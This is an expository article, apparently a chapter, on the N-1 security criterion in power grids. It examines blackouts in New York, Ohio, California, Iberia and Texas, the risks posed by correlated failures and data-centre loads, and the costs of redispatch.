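The city now had 4,282 MW of generation for 5,981 MW of demand. Automatic load shedding disconnected about 37 percent of the load and stopped the fall in frequency. But the city's long underground cables produce reactive power, and with so much load disconnected there was too much of it. Voltage rose by as much as 11.5 percent in places, and a generator producing 844 MW tripped as it absorbed the excess. By 9:36 p.m. the whole system had shut down. More than 8 million people lost power for 5 to 25 hours.

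The grid had been within its reliability limits before the first lightning strike. The two lines lost at 8:37 shared towers, but Con Edison classed their joint loss as a double contingency, so its operators did not have to guard against it. Lightning had caused only two such double outages in 15 years. FERC's staff called the classification "at least questionable" for a city so dependent on its power supply. They also noted that a different substation arrangement would have made the double loss a credible single contingency and so reduced the power the company could import.

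Even so, the grid survived this loss. Only one line exceeded its normal rating, and it stayed within its emergency rating. The operator then had 18 and a half minutes before lightning struck two more lines on shared towers. Con Edison classed the loss of this pair as a single contingency, which the grid was supposed to withstand. The bent relay contact made the loss worse than it should have been, so even a properly prepared grid might have been in trouble, though probably much less.

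The operator waited eight minutes before asking the plants for more power. He expected about 738 MW within ten minutes, but most of the plants responded more slowly than promised. Maintenance crews were inspecting several combustion turbines and had not told him that the turbines were unavailable. The New York Power Pool, which coordinated the state's utilities, required each company to put some of its reserve under automatic control, but Con Edison had not done so that night.

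The pool's utilities also shared reserves across the state, so much of the replacement power had to reach the city over the lines already short of capacity. The pool's economic dispatch program treated the state as one system, so after a failure it could assign more generation to cheap upstate plants and increase the overloads. FERC's staff found nothing in the program to prevent this and recommended that the pool modify its least-cost dispatch whenever an overloaded line had not returned to its normal rating.

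### Twenty-three minutes of overload

After the 8:56 strike, the main remaining line from the north carried 1,356 MW, a third more than its short-time emergency rating of 1,016 MW. The New Jersey tie carried 907 MW, above its short-time rating of 717 MW. Con Edison's procedures required operators to reduce such overloads within five minutes, and no other line failed for 23 minutes.

This was enough time to save the system. The operator could disconnect roughly 1,500 MW by remote control, about a quarter of the load and more than the shortage of about 1,200 MW. He could also have asked for maximum generation immediately, but he waited ten minutes. The line that had tripped because of the bent contact had no fault, and reclosing it before 9:19 might have worked. When he tried at 9:22, the surge of power was too great and the line tripped again.

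The operator spent much of the 23 minutes on the telephone with his supervisor, who was at home. The operator apparently thought the second western tie was still connected but carrying no power. The pool's dispatcher knew it was open and assumed the operator did too. The supervisor worked out the problem at about 9:08, which left 11 minutes before the next failure.

The operator then suggested opening the overloaded northern line, which would have made the shortage worse. His supervisor told him to lower the voltage instead, which reduces demand slightly (about 150 MW for a 5 percent reduction). The pool's dispatcher had already asked the operator several times to disconnect customers. When he finally tried to do so, after the 9:19 failure, nothing happened, probably because he had turned the master switch to the wrong position.

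FERC's staff concluded that the operator's failure to act was the most important cause of the blackout. They also held Con Edison's management responsible for poor preparation. A New York City commission blamed the management's concern with profit, but FERC's staff found complacency rather than a deliberate sacrifice of reliability. The missed deadline seems more important than the missing information, because even without knowing about the western tie, the operator could see that two lines were far above their limits.

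Con Edison changed its rules within weeks. Under a new "storm watch" procedure, operators cut imports during thunderstorms so that the grid can withstand further losses after the first. FERC's staff thought this would cost relatively little, because each storm lasts only a few hours. They also recommended automatic load shedding for overloaded ties, in case an operator failed to act.

The procedure was tested on 26 September 1977, when lightning and related failures took out eight transmission lines and four large generating units in 73 minutes. FERC's staff considered this more severe than the July strikes. Operators had already raised generation in the city by 100 MW and reduced the load on the ties. They lowered the voltage within nine minutes of the first strike and disconnected 325 MW of customers in Westchester County during the next 19 minutes. All those customers had power again within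 47 minutes, and the system did not collapse. Con Edison had also changed its control-room staffing and equipment since July, so the smaller imports may only partly explain the outcome.

### Ohio, 2003: an hour without N-1 security

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected eight US states and Ontario and left up to 50 million people without power, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). It began around Cleveland, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. A 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland tripped at 1:31 p.m., but the task force simulated the grid as it stood just before 3:05 p.m. and found that it was still secure, meaning it could withstand any single further loss.

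FirstEnergy then lost three 345 kV lines to trees that had grown too close to them:

- At 3:05, the Chamberlin-Harding line tripped while carrying 44 percent of its rated load.
- At 3:32, the Hanna-Juniper line tripped at 88 percent.
- At 3:41, the Star-South Canton line tripped at 93 percent.

None of these lines was overloaded. A line's rating assumes the space beneath it is clear, but FirstEnergy had not trimmed the trees adequately, so its dispatch could meet every limit in the software while a line was about to touch a tree.

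Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, including the weaker 138 kV network, which also began to fail. Just before 4:06, the Sammis-Star line tripped on overload, and the uncontrollable cascade began. The grid around Cleveland had been insecure for an hour, and FirstEnergy's operators had not known it for most of that time.

FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped working at 2:14 without warning. The operators' screens still displayed information, but nothing alerted them to the lines that had tripped. When a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly opened, the operators saw no alarm for it and discounted the report. FirstEnergy did not run a contingency analysis after losing the generating unit or the first line.

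The regional coordinator, MISO, might have caught the problem, but its state estimator was not working properly either. An analyst had switched off its automatic runs shortly after noon to correct an error and forgot to switch them back on. When MISO noticed, the estimator still could not find a good solution, because its network model showed a tripped line in another utility's area as in service. MISO did not restore regular automatic operation until 4:04, about two minutes before the cascade.

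The Ohio failure was therefore mainly a data failure. An N-1 calculation run on the grid's actual condition would have revealed the danger. The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* treated that conclusion as the main news from the final report.

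Capitanescu classes this blackout as one that went beyond the rule, because several lines failed for a shared reason. But he also writes that the operators had time to act and lacked the tools to see what was happening. He counts slow handling after a failure as falling short of the rule, so the blackout fits at least as well in that class. North American operators already had to restore N-1 security within 30 minutes of a loss, and the investigators listed FirstEnergy's failure to do so after 3:05 as a violation.

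The task force made 46 recommendations, and a 2005 law carried out the most important of them by making reliability standards enforceable. NERC also wrote a standard that requires owners to keep trees away from major transmission lines. The task force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) reviewed progress on each recommendation.

### Southern California, 2011: failures across a boundary

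On 8 September 2011, a technician at a substation near Yuma, Arizona, skipped a step while switching equipment, which tripped a 500 kV line that brought power west from the Phoenix area. Eleven minutes later, about 2.7 million customers in southern California, Arizona and northern Mexico had no power, including all of San Diego.

The line belonged to an Arizona utility, but some of its power moved onto the lower-voltage network of the Imperial Irrigation District, a smaller utility in California. Two transformers there overloaded and tripped within a minute, and the outages spread from one network to the next. The staffs of FERC and NERC investigated jointly and concluded in 2012 that the grid had not been N-1 secure even before the line tripped.

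The 500 kV line was an obvious candidate for any contingency list. But the utilities had coordinated poorly, and their studies had paid too little attention to neighbouring networks and to equipment below 100 kV. An operator could therefore test the loss of the line, find no violations on the equipment in the model, and miss the transformers that would overload in a neighbouring network.

The 2003 blackout had already shown that a reliability coordinator needs a wide view of the grid. After the 2011 blackout, NERC revised its standards to extend the half-hourly assessments to individual transmission operators, and FERC approved the revisions in 2015. But these assessments would not have helped in 2011 if the overloaded transformers were still missing from the model.

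European grid operators had similar trouble with coordination. In November 2006, an operator deliberately disconnected a line without checking how this would affect the grid's security. Other lines then overloaded, which split the European grid into three parts for two hours. Capitanescu puts the number of people affected at 10 million.

He also describes Italy's 2003 blackout, which began in Switzerland. Italy was importing about 7,000 MW at night when a Swiss line touched a tree and tripped, overloading two others. The Swiss operator was slow to coordinate with the Italian operator, who could have reduced the imports. The two overloaded lines tripped, the remaining ties failed within seconds, and 56 million people lost power for up to 16 hours. As in New York, the area that needed relief was importing heavily, and the people who saw the problem could not fix it alone.

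### Whether the fault lies in the rule

No secure grid collapsed after a single listed failure in these blackouts. New York's grid survived a loss larger than its operators had to prepare for, and Ohio's survived the loss of Chamberlin-Harding. In 2006 and 2011, the grid was already insecure when the fatal overloads began. The record here is good on the narrow question of whether N-1 security protects against one listed failure. Capitanescu concludes that the first step in preventing blackouts is to satisfy the existing criterion.

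This defence is limited because it partly depends on how the blackouts are classified. If a grid collapses after one failure, investigators can usually find something that made it insecure beforehand, such as a relay setting, an overgrown tree or a transformer missing from the model. A rule that people can follow only with perfect information would be of little use in practice.

The 30-minute deadline was partly to blame. In New York, the first two lightning strikes came 18 and a half minutes apart, and the next line failed 23 minutes after the second. In Ohio, the gaps between the four major line losses were 26, 10 and 24 minutes. All of these gaps were shorter than the deadline, so an operator who treated it as time to spare could have lost the next line before it passed.

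These failures were not independent. One storm caused both strikes in New York, and poor tree trimming caused all three of the early line losses in Ohio. Once the lines were overloaded, each failure also made the next more likely. Commonwealth Associates' *Overview of the North American Electric Power System*, an appendix that reprints the task force's chapter on the rules, warns that several failures in a small area are likely to be interdependent. New York's storm watch, which requires a larger margin before the storm arrives, addresses this better than demanding faster operators would.

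The rule also depends on operating limits and contingency lists that people write, sometimes with money at stake. The trees in Ohio made the line ratings wrong, as the relay settings at Beck had made the operators' limits wrong in 1965. In New York, Con Edison classed the loss of two lines on the same towers as a double contingency, which left room for more cheap imports. FERC's staff found that this did not clearly violate the criteria. The company could therefore comply with the rule while running the grid with less protection than the rule seemed to offer.

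Another weakness is that operators are reluctant to use the last remedy, which is to disconnect customers while every remaining line still works. If no second failure follows, the disconnection will look like a needless blackout. In 1977 the operator had the authority and equipment to do it, and the pool repeatedly asked him to, but he still delayed. Automatic load shedding on overloaded ties avoids this delay, although it can also disconnect customers by mistake.

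Capitanescu doubts that stronger lines would be an effective remedy on their own. Economic pressure tends to push the grid back towards its limits, so new capacity can end up carrying more cheap power instead of providing more margin. Turkey's 2015 blackout, which cut off 70 million people, shows why it is important to adjust the dispatch to the lines actually available. Four important lines were out of service for maintenance, and the operators were running the remaining grid without N-1 security.

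These investigations cannot show how often operators break the rule, because they cover blackouts and not the insecure hours in which no second line failed. Operators may have run their grids insecurely many times without consequence, as FirstEnergy would have done if the trees had been a little shorter. Operators have also restored security after many ordinary failures that the public never noticed.

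## Blackouts and near misses outside the rule's list

Blackouts in the second of Capitanescu's two classes start with a combination of failures that nobody had prepared for. The most thoroughly investigated recent case is the blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut power to about 55 million people in Spain and Portugal during mild, sunny weather.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. It considers the event the first of its kind, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). Engineers had usually worried about voltage falling too low, but in Spain it rose too high.

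### Iberia, 2025: a cascade of high voltage

On 28 April 2025, three groups of power plants in Spain disconnected within 21 seconds, and the whole Iberian Peninsula lost power soon afterwards. The times and losses below come from ENTSO-E's briefing *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the panel's 472-page report.

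| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:03 to 12:22 p.m. | Power and voltage oscillate twice, for a few minutes each time, and operators act to damp the swings |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise, and large renewable plants begin to cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of wind and solar plants |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants producing 727 MW trip near Badajoz |
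| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants producing 928 MW trip in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips |

The three trips removed 2,010 MW. Continental Europe sizes its fastest reserves to cover a loss of 3,000 MW, so a shortage of power doesn't explain the collapse.

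*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains how voltage can rise uncontrollably. A transmission line both produces and consumes reactive power. Production depends on the line's voltage, which changes little, while consumption depends on the square of its current. If the current halves, consumption falls to a quarter and production stays about the same. The surplus raises the voltage, so lightly loaded lines tend to have high voltage.

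Many of the plants in southern Spain were absorbing reactive power, which helped hold the voltage down. The plants behind the Granada transformer were absorbing 165 megavars (the unit of reactive power) when it tripped. The grid lost that absorption, and the lines that had carried the plants' output became more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage at other plants until their overvoltage protection disconnected them, and each new trip raised the voltage further.

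The collapse in Spain was nearly the reverse of the cascades in New York and Ohio, where each outage overloaded the remaining lines. Lower flows brought the Spanish grid closer to collapse, but SCED limits how much power a line may carry, so in its calculation a lower flow is always at least as safe as a higher one.

### Why there was so little margin

Spain allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so a voltage within the operating limit could be almost high enough to disconnect a plant. Some plants had protection set to trip at voltages below the required level.

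Most renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that a plant with a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 megavars for every megawatt it produces. When the large renewable plants cut their output by 500 MW, they therefore also stopped absorbing about 100 megavars, just as the grid needed them to absorb more. Their inverters could have adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, but Spanish rules didn't require it. Portugal required it of renewable plants above 1 MW, and had no voltage problem until Spain's collapse spread.

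Conventional plants were supposed to control the voltage. Only ten were doing so, fewer than usual, because a fire had put one out of service and a replacement did not connect in time. Spanish rules required such plants to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75 percent of the time. Some fell short and faced no financial penalty. Even a plant that complied might not have helped much, since the rules did not specify how quickly plants had to respond.

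Operators could also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors a few minutes earlier, when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. To reconnect each one, someone had to decide to do it and then switch it by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. In France, about half the reactors can switch automatically.

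The operators' response to the oscillations used up more of the margin. According to *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026), about 35 percent of the 400 kV network in central and southern Spain, by length, was out of service at nine that morning. Operators had opened most of those lines on purpose to keep the voltage down, but this left the network weaker and more prone to oscillate. After noon they reconnected about ten lines and reduced exports to France. The oscillations died away, but each line now carried less power, and the voltage rose.

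Both measures would have counted as improvements in a calculation that checks only for overloads. The operators were also following a protocol that Spain and France had agreed on for handling oscillations. The protocol worked for that purpose, and at 12:32 the voltage was still within the Spanish limits.

### Whether the grid was N-1 secure

The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the system was N-1 secure according to all the grid operators' coordination calculations that morning. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), attributes the blackout to cumulative circumstances that "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion".

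Whether Spain's blackout went beyond the N-1 rule depends on how one counts the failures. The first large loss was one transformer, which is an ordinary contingency under the European rule. If the later trips were separate failures, the grid suffered far more in half a minute than any N-1 grid has to withstand. The consultancy Watt-Logic counts the successive losses this way and reaches N-12. But if the first trip caused the others, the grid failed to survive a single contingency, so it had not been N-1 secure.

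The second way of counting seems closer to the rule's purpose. Nobody would excuse the 1965 blackout by calling it N-5, since the loss of one line out of Beck tripped the other four. In Spain, though, the transformer was not the only cause. The voltage had been rising for almost a minute before the transformer tripped, and the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the 928 MW group disconnected.

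The calculations could miss the danger because, as Albustami and Taha point out, contingency analysis doesn't check the voltage inside each plant or collector network, where the overvoltage relays measure it. When the Granada transformer tripped, its 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, which would have been acceptable even in Portugal, but the voltage on its other side was high enough to trigger its protection.

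Albustami and Taha propose a test that predicts the voltage at every such relay in the seconds after an event. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-bus grid built to reproduce the Spanish mechanism, the test flagged every event that led to a second trip within those seconds. Operators would need to know the relay settings to use it, although the method can bound missing data.

It is unclear how well Spain's own tools performed. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit, reviewed the Spanish reports and the panel's earlier factual report in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), and found that none of them gives the output of contingency analysis. EPRI also counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. At that pace, operators could change the grid faster than the programs could check it.

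In the 28 April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent above nominal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced by the blog gruizlegal (2026) in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)*. The official incident scale counts such a deviation as a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so this one did not count.

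### Why load shedding could not stop it

Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries. It started between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22, after the frequency had begun to fall, but the voltage had already been out of control for several seconds.

As in New York in 1977, disconnecting customers raised the voltage further. But according to Bialek, the investigation found that the grid would have collapsed even if the load-shedding scheme had been blocked.

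More rotating machinery would not have prevented the blackout either. When the panel simulated Spain with much higher inertia, its grid still fell out of step with the rest of Europe because the plants tripped too quickly. The simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel's recommendations, which are voluntary, include automatic control of reactors, voltage control by renewable plants wherever possible, and defence plans that respond to fast changes in voltage.

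### The dispute over responsibility

The panel did not assign liability. Red Eléctrica blames the power plants, arguing that some disconnected while the voltage was still within the legal range and that conventional plants failed to absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. The company had assumed in its daily calculations that every plant would comply.

The utilities Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned work that points back at the operator. Rouco notes that the grid is supposed to survive a sudden loss of 3,000 MW of generation, and that it collapsed after losing much less. He and his colleagues simulated how much renewable generation could disconnect before the voltage ran away at one southern substation:

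| Case | Generation that could disconnect |
| --- | --- |
| The grid at 12:30 p.m. | 1,268 MW |
| With the plants that ran on 30 April, including five gas-fired units in Andalusia | 2,758 MW |
| With the line and reactor switching since noon reversed | 2,964 MW |

He concludes that the south and centre had too few conventional plants. His figures are preliminary, and the utilities that paid for them own plants whose performance is in question. But the figures fit the panel's finding that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. They don't show that reversing the switching would have been safe, since the oscillations might have continued.

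The same two companies paid for EPRI's review. EPRI listened to control-room recordings that Endesa supplied, in which operators discussed a shortage of plants that could control voltage in the south. They mentioned the market's merit order, the ranking of plants by price, as an obstacle to getting more. The recordings don't show whether the operators thought they could start a plant out of order. EPRI also cites Red Eléctrica's account that emergency actions were taken in order of competitiveness rather than effectiveness. If that is right, cost was still influencing decisions after the operators knew the grid was in trouble.

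Spain's regulator also bears some responsibility. According to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), Red Eléctrica had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewable plants and was waiting for approval to change the rules. In October 2025, six months after the blackout, it began authorising renewable plants to control voltage.

In April 2026 the regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" breaches of electricity law, and five proceedings against each of the large generating companies for alleged "serious" breaches. Red Eléctrica denies wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. The results were not yet known when Bialek published his paper in August.

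The evidence partly supports both accounts. Plants did trip too early and absorb too little. But an operator who assumes that every plant will comply has no margin if many don't, and there is good reason to expect that some won't comply with a rule that carries no penalty.

### How correlation changes the odds

The N-1 criterion lets operators ignore most double failures because they are supposed to be rare. This is reasonable if failures are nearly independent, but a common cause can make a double failure much more likely than one would calculate from the separate failure rates.

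Suppose each of two lines trips once a year on average, and operators need half an hour after a trip to prepare for the next. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so the chance p that a given line trips in any one of them is 1/17,520. If the lines trip independently, both trip in the same half-hour with probability p², or about once in 17,520 years.

The general formula is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If one trip in 20 also takes out the other line, P(B given A) is 0.05, and the expected time between double losses drops to 20 years. Each line still trips once a year, so its own outage record looks the same as before.

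The lines don't have to affect each other for this to happen. Suppose half of each line's trips fall within the same 20 stormy hours a year. Those hours contain 40 half-hours, so the chance that a line trips in any one of them is 0.5/40, or 1.25 percent. Even if the two lines trip independently during the storms, both will trip in the same half-hour about 0.006 times a year.

| Assumption | Average time between double losses |
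| --- | --- |
| Independent trips | 17,520 years |
| Half the trips in 20 shared hours of storm | 160 years |
| One trip in 20 takes out both lines | 20 years |

Contingency lists account for correlated failures that engineers have noticed, such as the loss of two lines on the same towers. If nobody has noticed that two failures are correlated, the pair stays off the list, and operators treat the failures as independent.

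The 30-minute deadline also relies on failures being nearly independent. On 4 July 2025, a broken wire tripped a 400 kV line in the Czech Republic. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the system fell unexpectedly, and other lines became increasingly overloaded, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). When generation fell, the operators had used less than a tenth of the time that the North American rule would allow.

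### Texas, 2021: cold as a common cause

In February 2021 extreme cold disabled power plants across Texas and cut off much of their fuel. FERC and NERC jointly found that an average of 34,000 MW of generation, equal to nearly half of the state's record winter demand, was unavailable for more than two days. Frozen equipment was the largest cause of the outages, followed by fuel problems, mostly with natural gas.

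ERCOT sized its fastest reserves for the sudden loss of about 2,750 MW, roughly the output of the two largest generating units in Texas. Reserves of that size work well when one plant breaks down, but they offered little protection here because the cold kept disabling more plants after the reserves were gone. Testing the loss of each plant on the list, one at a time, would not have shown operators what the cold would do to all of them.

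The electricity and gas systems also depended on each other. Wells and processing plants froze, so power stations received less gas. When ERCOT ordered utilities to disconnect customers, some gas facilities lost power because their owners had not registered them as critical, which reduced the gas supply further.

Assuming that plants fail independently would have made such an event look impossible. If 100 equal plants were each out of service 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, the chance of at least half being out at once would be less than 1 in 10²³. But by ERCOT's count, nearly half of the installed capacity was unavailable at the worst point. The cold also had a precedent in February 2011, when a freeze forced blackouts in Texas and federal investigators afterwards recommended better protection for plants.

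Load shedding prevented a total collapse, unlike in Spain. Early on 15 February the frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes, protection would have begun to disconnect more generators. Operators ordered large cuts in demand and the frequency recovered. At the peak they had disconnected 20,000 MW of demand, and more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm.

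### Hidden failures in protection

A relay can have a defect that does no harm until something else goes wrong nearby. The engineers Arun Phadke and James Thorp called this a hidden failure in the 1990s. One example is the bent relay contact that disconnected a healthy line in New York in 1977.

Hidden failures make outages dependent on one another. Suppose a fault on one line exposes four neighbouring relays to unusual currents, and each has a 2 percent chance of a defect that would make it trip wrongly. The chance that at least one trips wrongly is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 percent. None of them would trip on an ordinary day, so the defects don't show up in their operating records.

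Contingency lists include breakers that fail to open, but they generally don't include healthy equipment that disconnects when it shouldn't, because almost any relay could cause this and the number of combinations would be enormous. Engineers can instead look for the defects that cause these disconnections. After the Iberian blackout, the panel recommended a routine check whenever a generator trips unexpectedly in normal operation. Such checks might have helped Spain, since EPRI found that overvoltage protection had been disconnecting plants and customers there for some time before the blackout.

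### Solar plants and data centres that disconnect together

Many devices with similar software can react to the same disturbance in the same way. In August 2016 a wildfire in southern California caused a short circuit on a 500 kV line. The relays cleared it quickly, but nearly 1,200 MW of solar generation disconnected or stopped producing. NERC's investigators found that many inverters had miscalculated the frequency from the distorted voltage and registered a dangerous drop, though the grid's frequency had barely changed.

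In June 2022, a fault near Odessa, Texas, caused the grid to lose about 1,700 MW of solar generation and more than 800 MW from conventional plants. On the rule's list, each solar plant was a separate generator, far smaller than the largest loss that operators prepare for. But a single fault could disconnect many of them at once, so the largest credible loss depended on software settings as much as on the size of any plant.

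The same can happen to demand. On 10 July 2024, equipment on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia failed, and the line's automatic attempts to reconnect caused six short voltage dips in less than 90 seconds. The grid withstood the dips, but dozens of data centres switched to their backup supplies, removing about 1,500 MW of demand. Many of their power systems stay on backup after three disturbances within a minute, until someone reconnects them by hand.

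This was a near miss at most. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to bring the voltage back down, but no cascade followed. However, NPCC's list doesn't include a sudden loss of demand at dozens of sites where nothing has broken. A larger loss could raise the voltage enough to trip power plants, as happened in Spain's blackout.

The sites respond together because they have similar equipment. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* lists backup supplies, cooling drives and the customers' own protection among the systems that react to brief dips. Planners often lack models of these systems. In a draft alert, NERC (2026) acknowledges that planning studies had not predicted the losses of load.

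On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, about "computational loads", which include AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres. It was the third such alert in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC had recommended good practices in an earlier alert in September 2025, and the responses showed that grid companies generally lacked sufficient processes for these customers, according to its *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026).

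The May alert sets out seven "essential actions" on how grid companies model, study, connect, monitor and protect against such loads. Companies had until August to answer 33 questions about their progress. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that the actions are not mandatory and that companies face no penalty for ignoring them. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says the matter is urgent because customers' demand can drop or oscillate within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond.

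The alert is addressed to grid companies, but a data centre's owner controls the settings that disconnect it. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) therefore proposes a new category of registered company, so that reliability standards would apply directly to large computational loads. Comments on who should belong to this category were due by 15 May 2026. The standards could require data centres to stay connected through brief dips, or at least to give planners the information they need to add a simultaneous disconnection to the contingency list.

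## What the margin costs, what the record shows and what might replace it

Adding a failure to the contingency list either leaves the cost of the cheapest acceptable dispatch unchanged or raises it by forcing operators to use more expensive plants. Official totals for the cost of network limits run to billions a year, but it is hard to tell how much of this the N-1 criterion causes, and even harder to tell how many blackouts it prevents.

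### Redispatch and congestion

The German electricity market matches buyers with sellers as if the lines inside the country had no limits. In a step called redispatch, grid operators then tell some plants to produce more and others less until the grid is N-1 secure. *Towards Stochastic (N-1)-Secure Redispatch* (Molodchyk, Drögehorn and colleagues, 2025) cites the German regulator's figure of €2.9 billion for the cost of redispatch in 2024.

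US market operators include line limits in the dispatch from the start, so the cost is included in electricity prices. PJM's market monitor calculated that penalty factors accounted for about $6 billion of real-time energy costs in PJM in the first half of 2026.

Neither figure is the cost of N-1 alone. German operators would need some redispatch even if lines never failed, because the market can schedule more power than the intact grid can carry. The total also depends on fuel prices and the weather, and it omits any trade that operators ruled out before the market opened.

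The PJM figure measures what customers pay, and payments can fall while production costs rise. In the three-bus triangle, the market operator collects $30 for each megawatt-hour that moves from the cheap side to the expensive side. Adding the N-1 criterion cuts that flow from 270 to 200 MW, so the operator's revenue falls from $8,100 to $6,000 an hour, even though production costs rise by $2,100 an hour.

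To isolate the cost of the rule, one has to solve the same dispatch under different rules and change nothing else.

### Stricter and looser rules in New England

In his University of Illinois dissertation, *Multiarea System Reliability*, Guler (2009) made this comparison for New England's day-ahead market. He used the real bids, network data and market software from the second half of 2005 and the first half of 2006.

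New England's rule covered single failures and the loss of certain pairs of lines into four areas that import power, including Boston and Connecticut. The dispatch had to be safe after a single failure without further action, but operators could rely on corrective action after the loss of a pair. Guler tested a looser rule that ignored the pairs and a stricter one that also required the dispatch to be safe without corrective action after the loss of a pair.

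He measured the effect on the market's surplus, which is the value buyers placed on the power minus the price sellers asked for it. The table gives the average change as a share of the average daily surplus under the actual rule.

| Rule | Before 9 October 2005 | After 9 October 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looser: ignore the pairs | +0.91% | +0.11% |
| Stricter: preventive security for the pairs | −2.10% | −0.63% |

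On the worst day, the stricter rule reduced the surplus by 6.7 percent in the earlier period and 2.0 percent in the later one.

On the dividing date, a buyer with about a quarter of the region's demand changed its bidding so that all of its demand depended on the price. Before then, only about 10 percent had.

A limit costs less when demand responds to price. Suppose distant power costs $20 per megawatt-hour, local power costs $50, and a customer values the power at $35. If a limit blocks one megawatt-hour of distant power and the local plant replaces it, production costs rise by $30. If the customer goes without, the loss is only $15, the difference between the $35 value of the power and its $20 cost.

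Guler concludes that a stricter rule need not make the market less efficient if enough demand responds to price and operators use corrective action well. His averages support a weaker claim, since the stricter rule still reduced the surplus after October, though by less than before.

The season may also explain part of the difference. The earlier period included July and August, when demand was highest, while the later one ran from autumn to spring. Guler found that the paired-line limits into Boston were binding in the earlier period but not always in the later one.

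The surplus excludes the harm from blackouts, so these figures measure only the cost of the protection. Guler considered the gain from ignoring the pairs too small to pursue and preferred the existing rule to both alternatives.

### The reliability record

NERC reviews the North American grid every year. Its *North American bulk power system performed reliably in 2025* reports that the grid was reliable that year but that new risks are reducing the margin for error. One of them is that power plants are breaking down more often. *NERC 2026 State of Reliability Bears Warnings for Colorado*, from the Independence Institute, an advocacy group, quotes NERC's figure for the forced outage rate, which measures how much generation is unavailable because of breakdowns. The rate reached 9.2 percent in 2025, after rarely exceeding 8 percent before.

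Transmission outages were becoming shorter and less severe, according to NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges*. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports that Hurricane Helene caused a record number of transmission outages in 2024, but that the grid recovered in half the average time for earlier Category 4 hurricanes. Operators did not have to disconnect customers in any of the major winter storms the review covered.

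Two winter storms, Fern and Gianna, tested the grid again in early 2026. FERC and NERC found no significant disruptions, according to T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements* (2026). They credited better preparation, new cold-weather standards and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy that made more plants available. But Jim Robb, NERC's chief executive, said several problems had brought the system "close to the edge".

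It is hard to credit any of this to N-1 in particular, because cold-weather standards keep plants from freezing and an emergency order can add supply that no dispatch rule would have provided. A better measure would be how many listed failures the grid survived without cutting off customers, but even a long run of successes can mislead.

PJM's record before the 1967 blackout shows why. The pool had lost generators about 150 times without a blackout. If each loss had the same independent chance of causing one, that chance was below about 2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But the Muddy Run loss was larger than any of these, so the record was weak evidence of the risk it posed. PJM also achieved that record before the written criteria of the late 1960s, so the criteria can't explain it.

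### The largest blackouts

Annual averages are also a poor guide because a few very large blackouts account for much of the harm. In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009), Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman analysed the number of customers affected by US blackouts between 1984 and 2002. For blackouts that affected at least 230,000 customers, the data fitted a power law:

P(at least s customers) ∝ s^−1.3

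Under this formula, a blackout ten times as large is about 20 times as rare. Blackouts of at least 2.3 million customers would therefore make up only 5 percent of this group but account for about half of all the customers affected. (The true share would be somewhat lower, because a blackout cannot affect more customers than the grid has.)

Under such a distribution, about one blackout in 400 from this group would affect at least 23 million customers. If sizes followed an exponential distribution with the same average, fewer than one in a trillion would.

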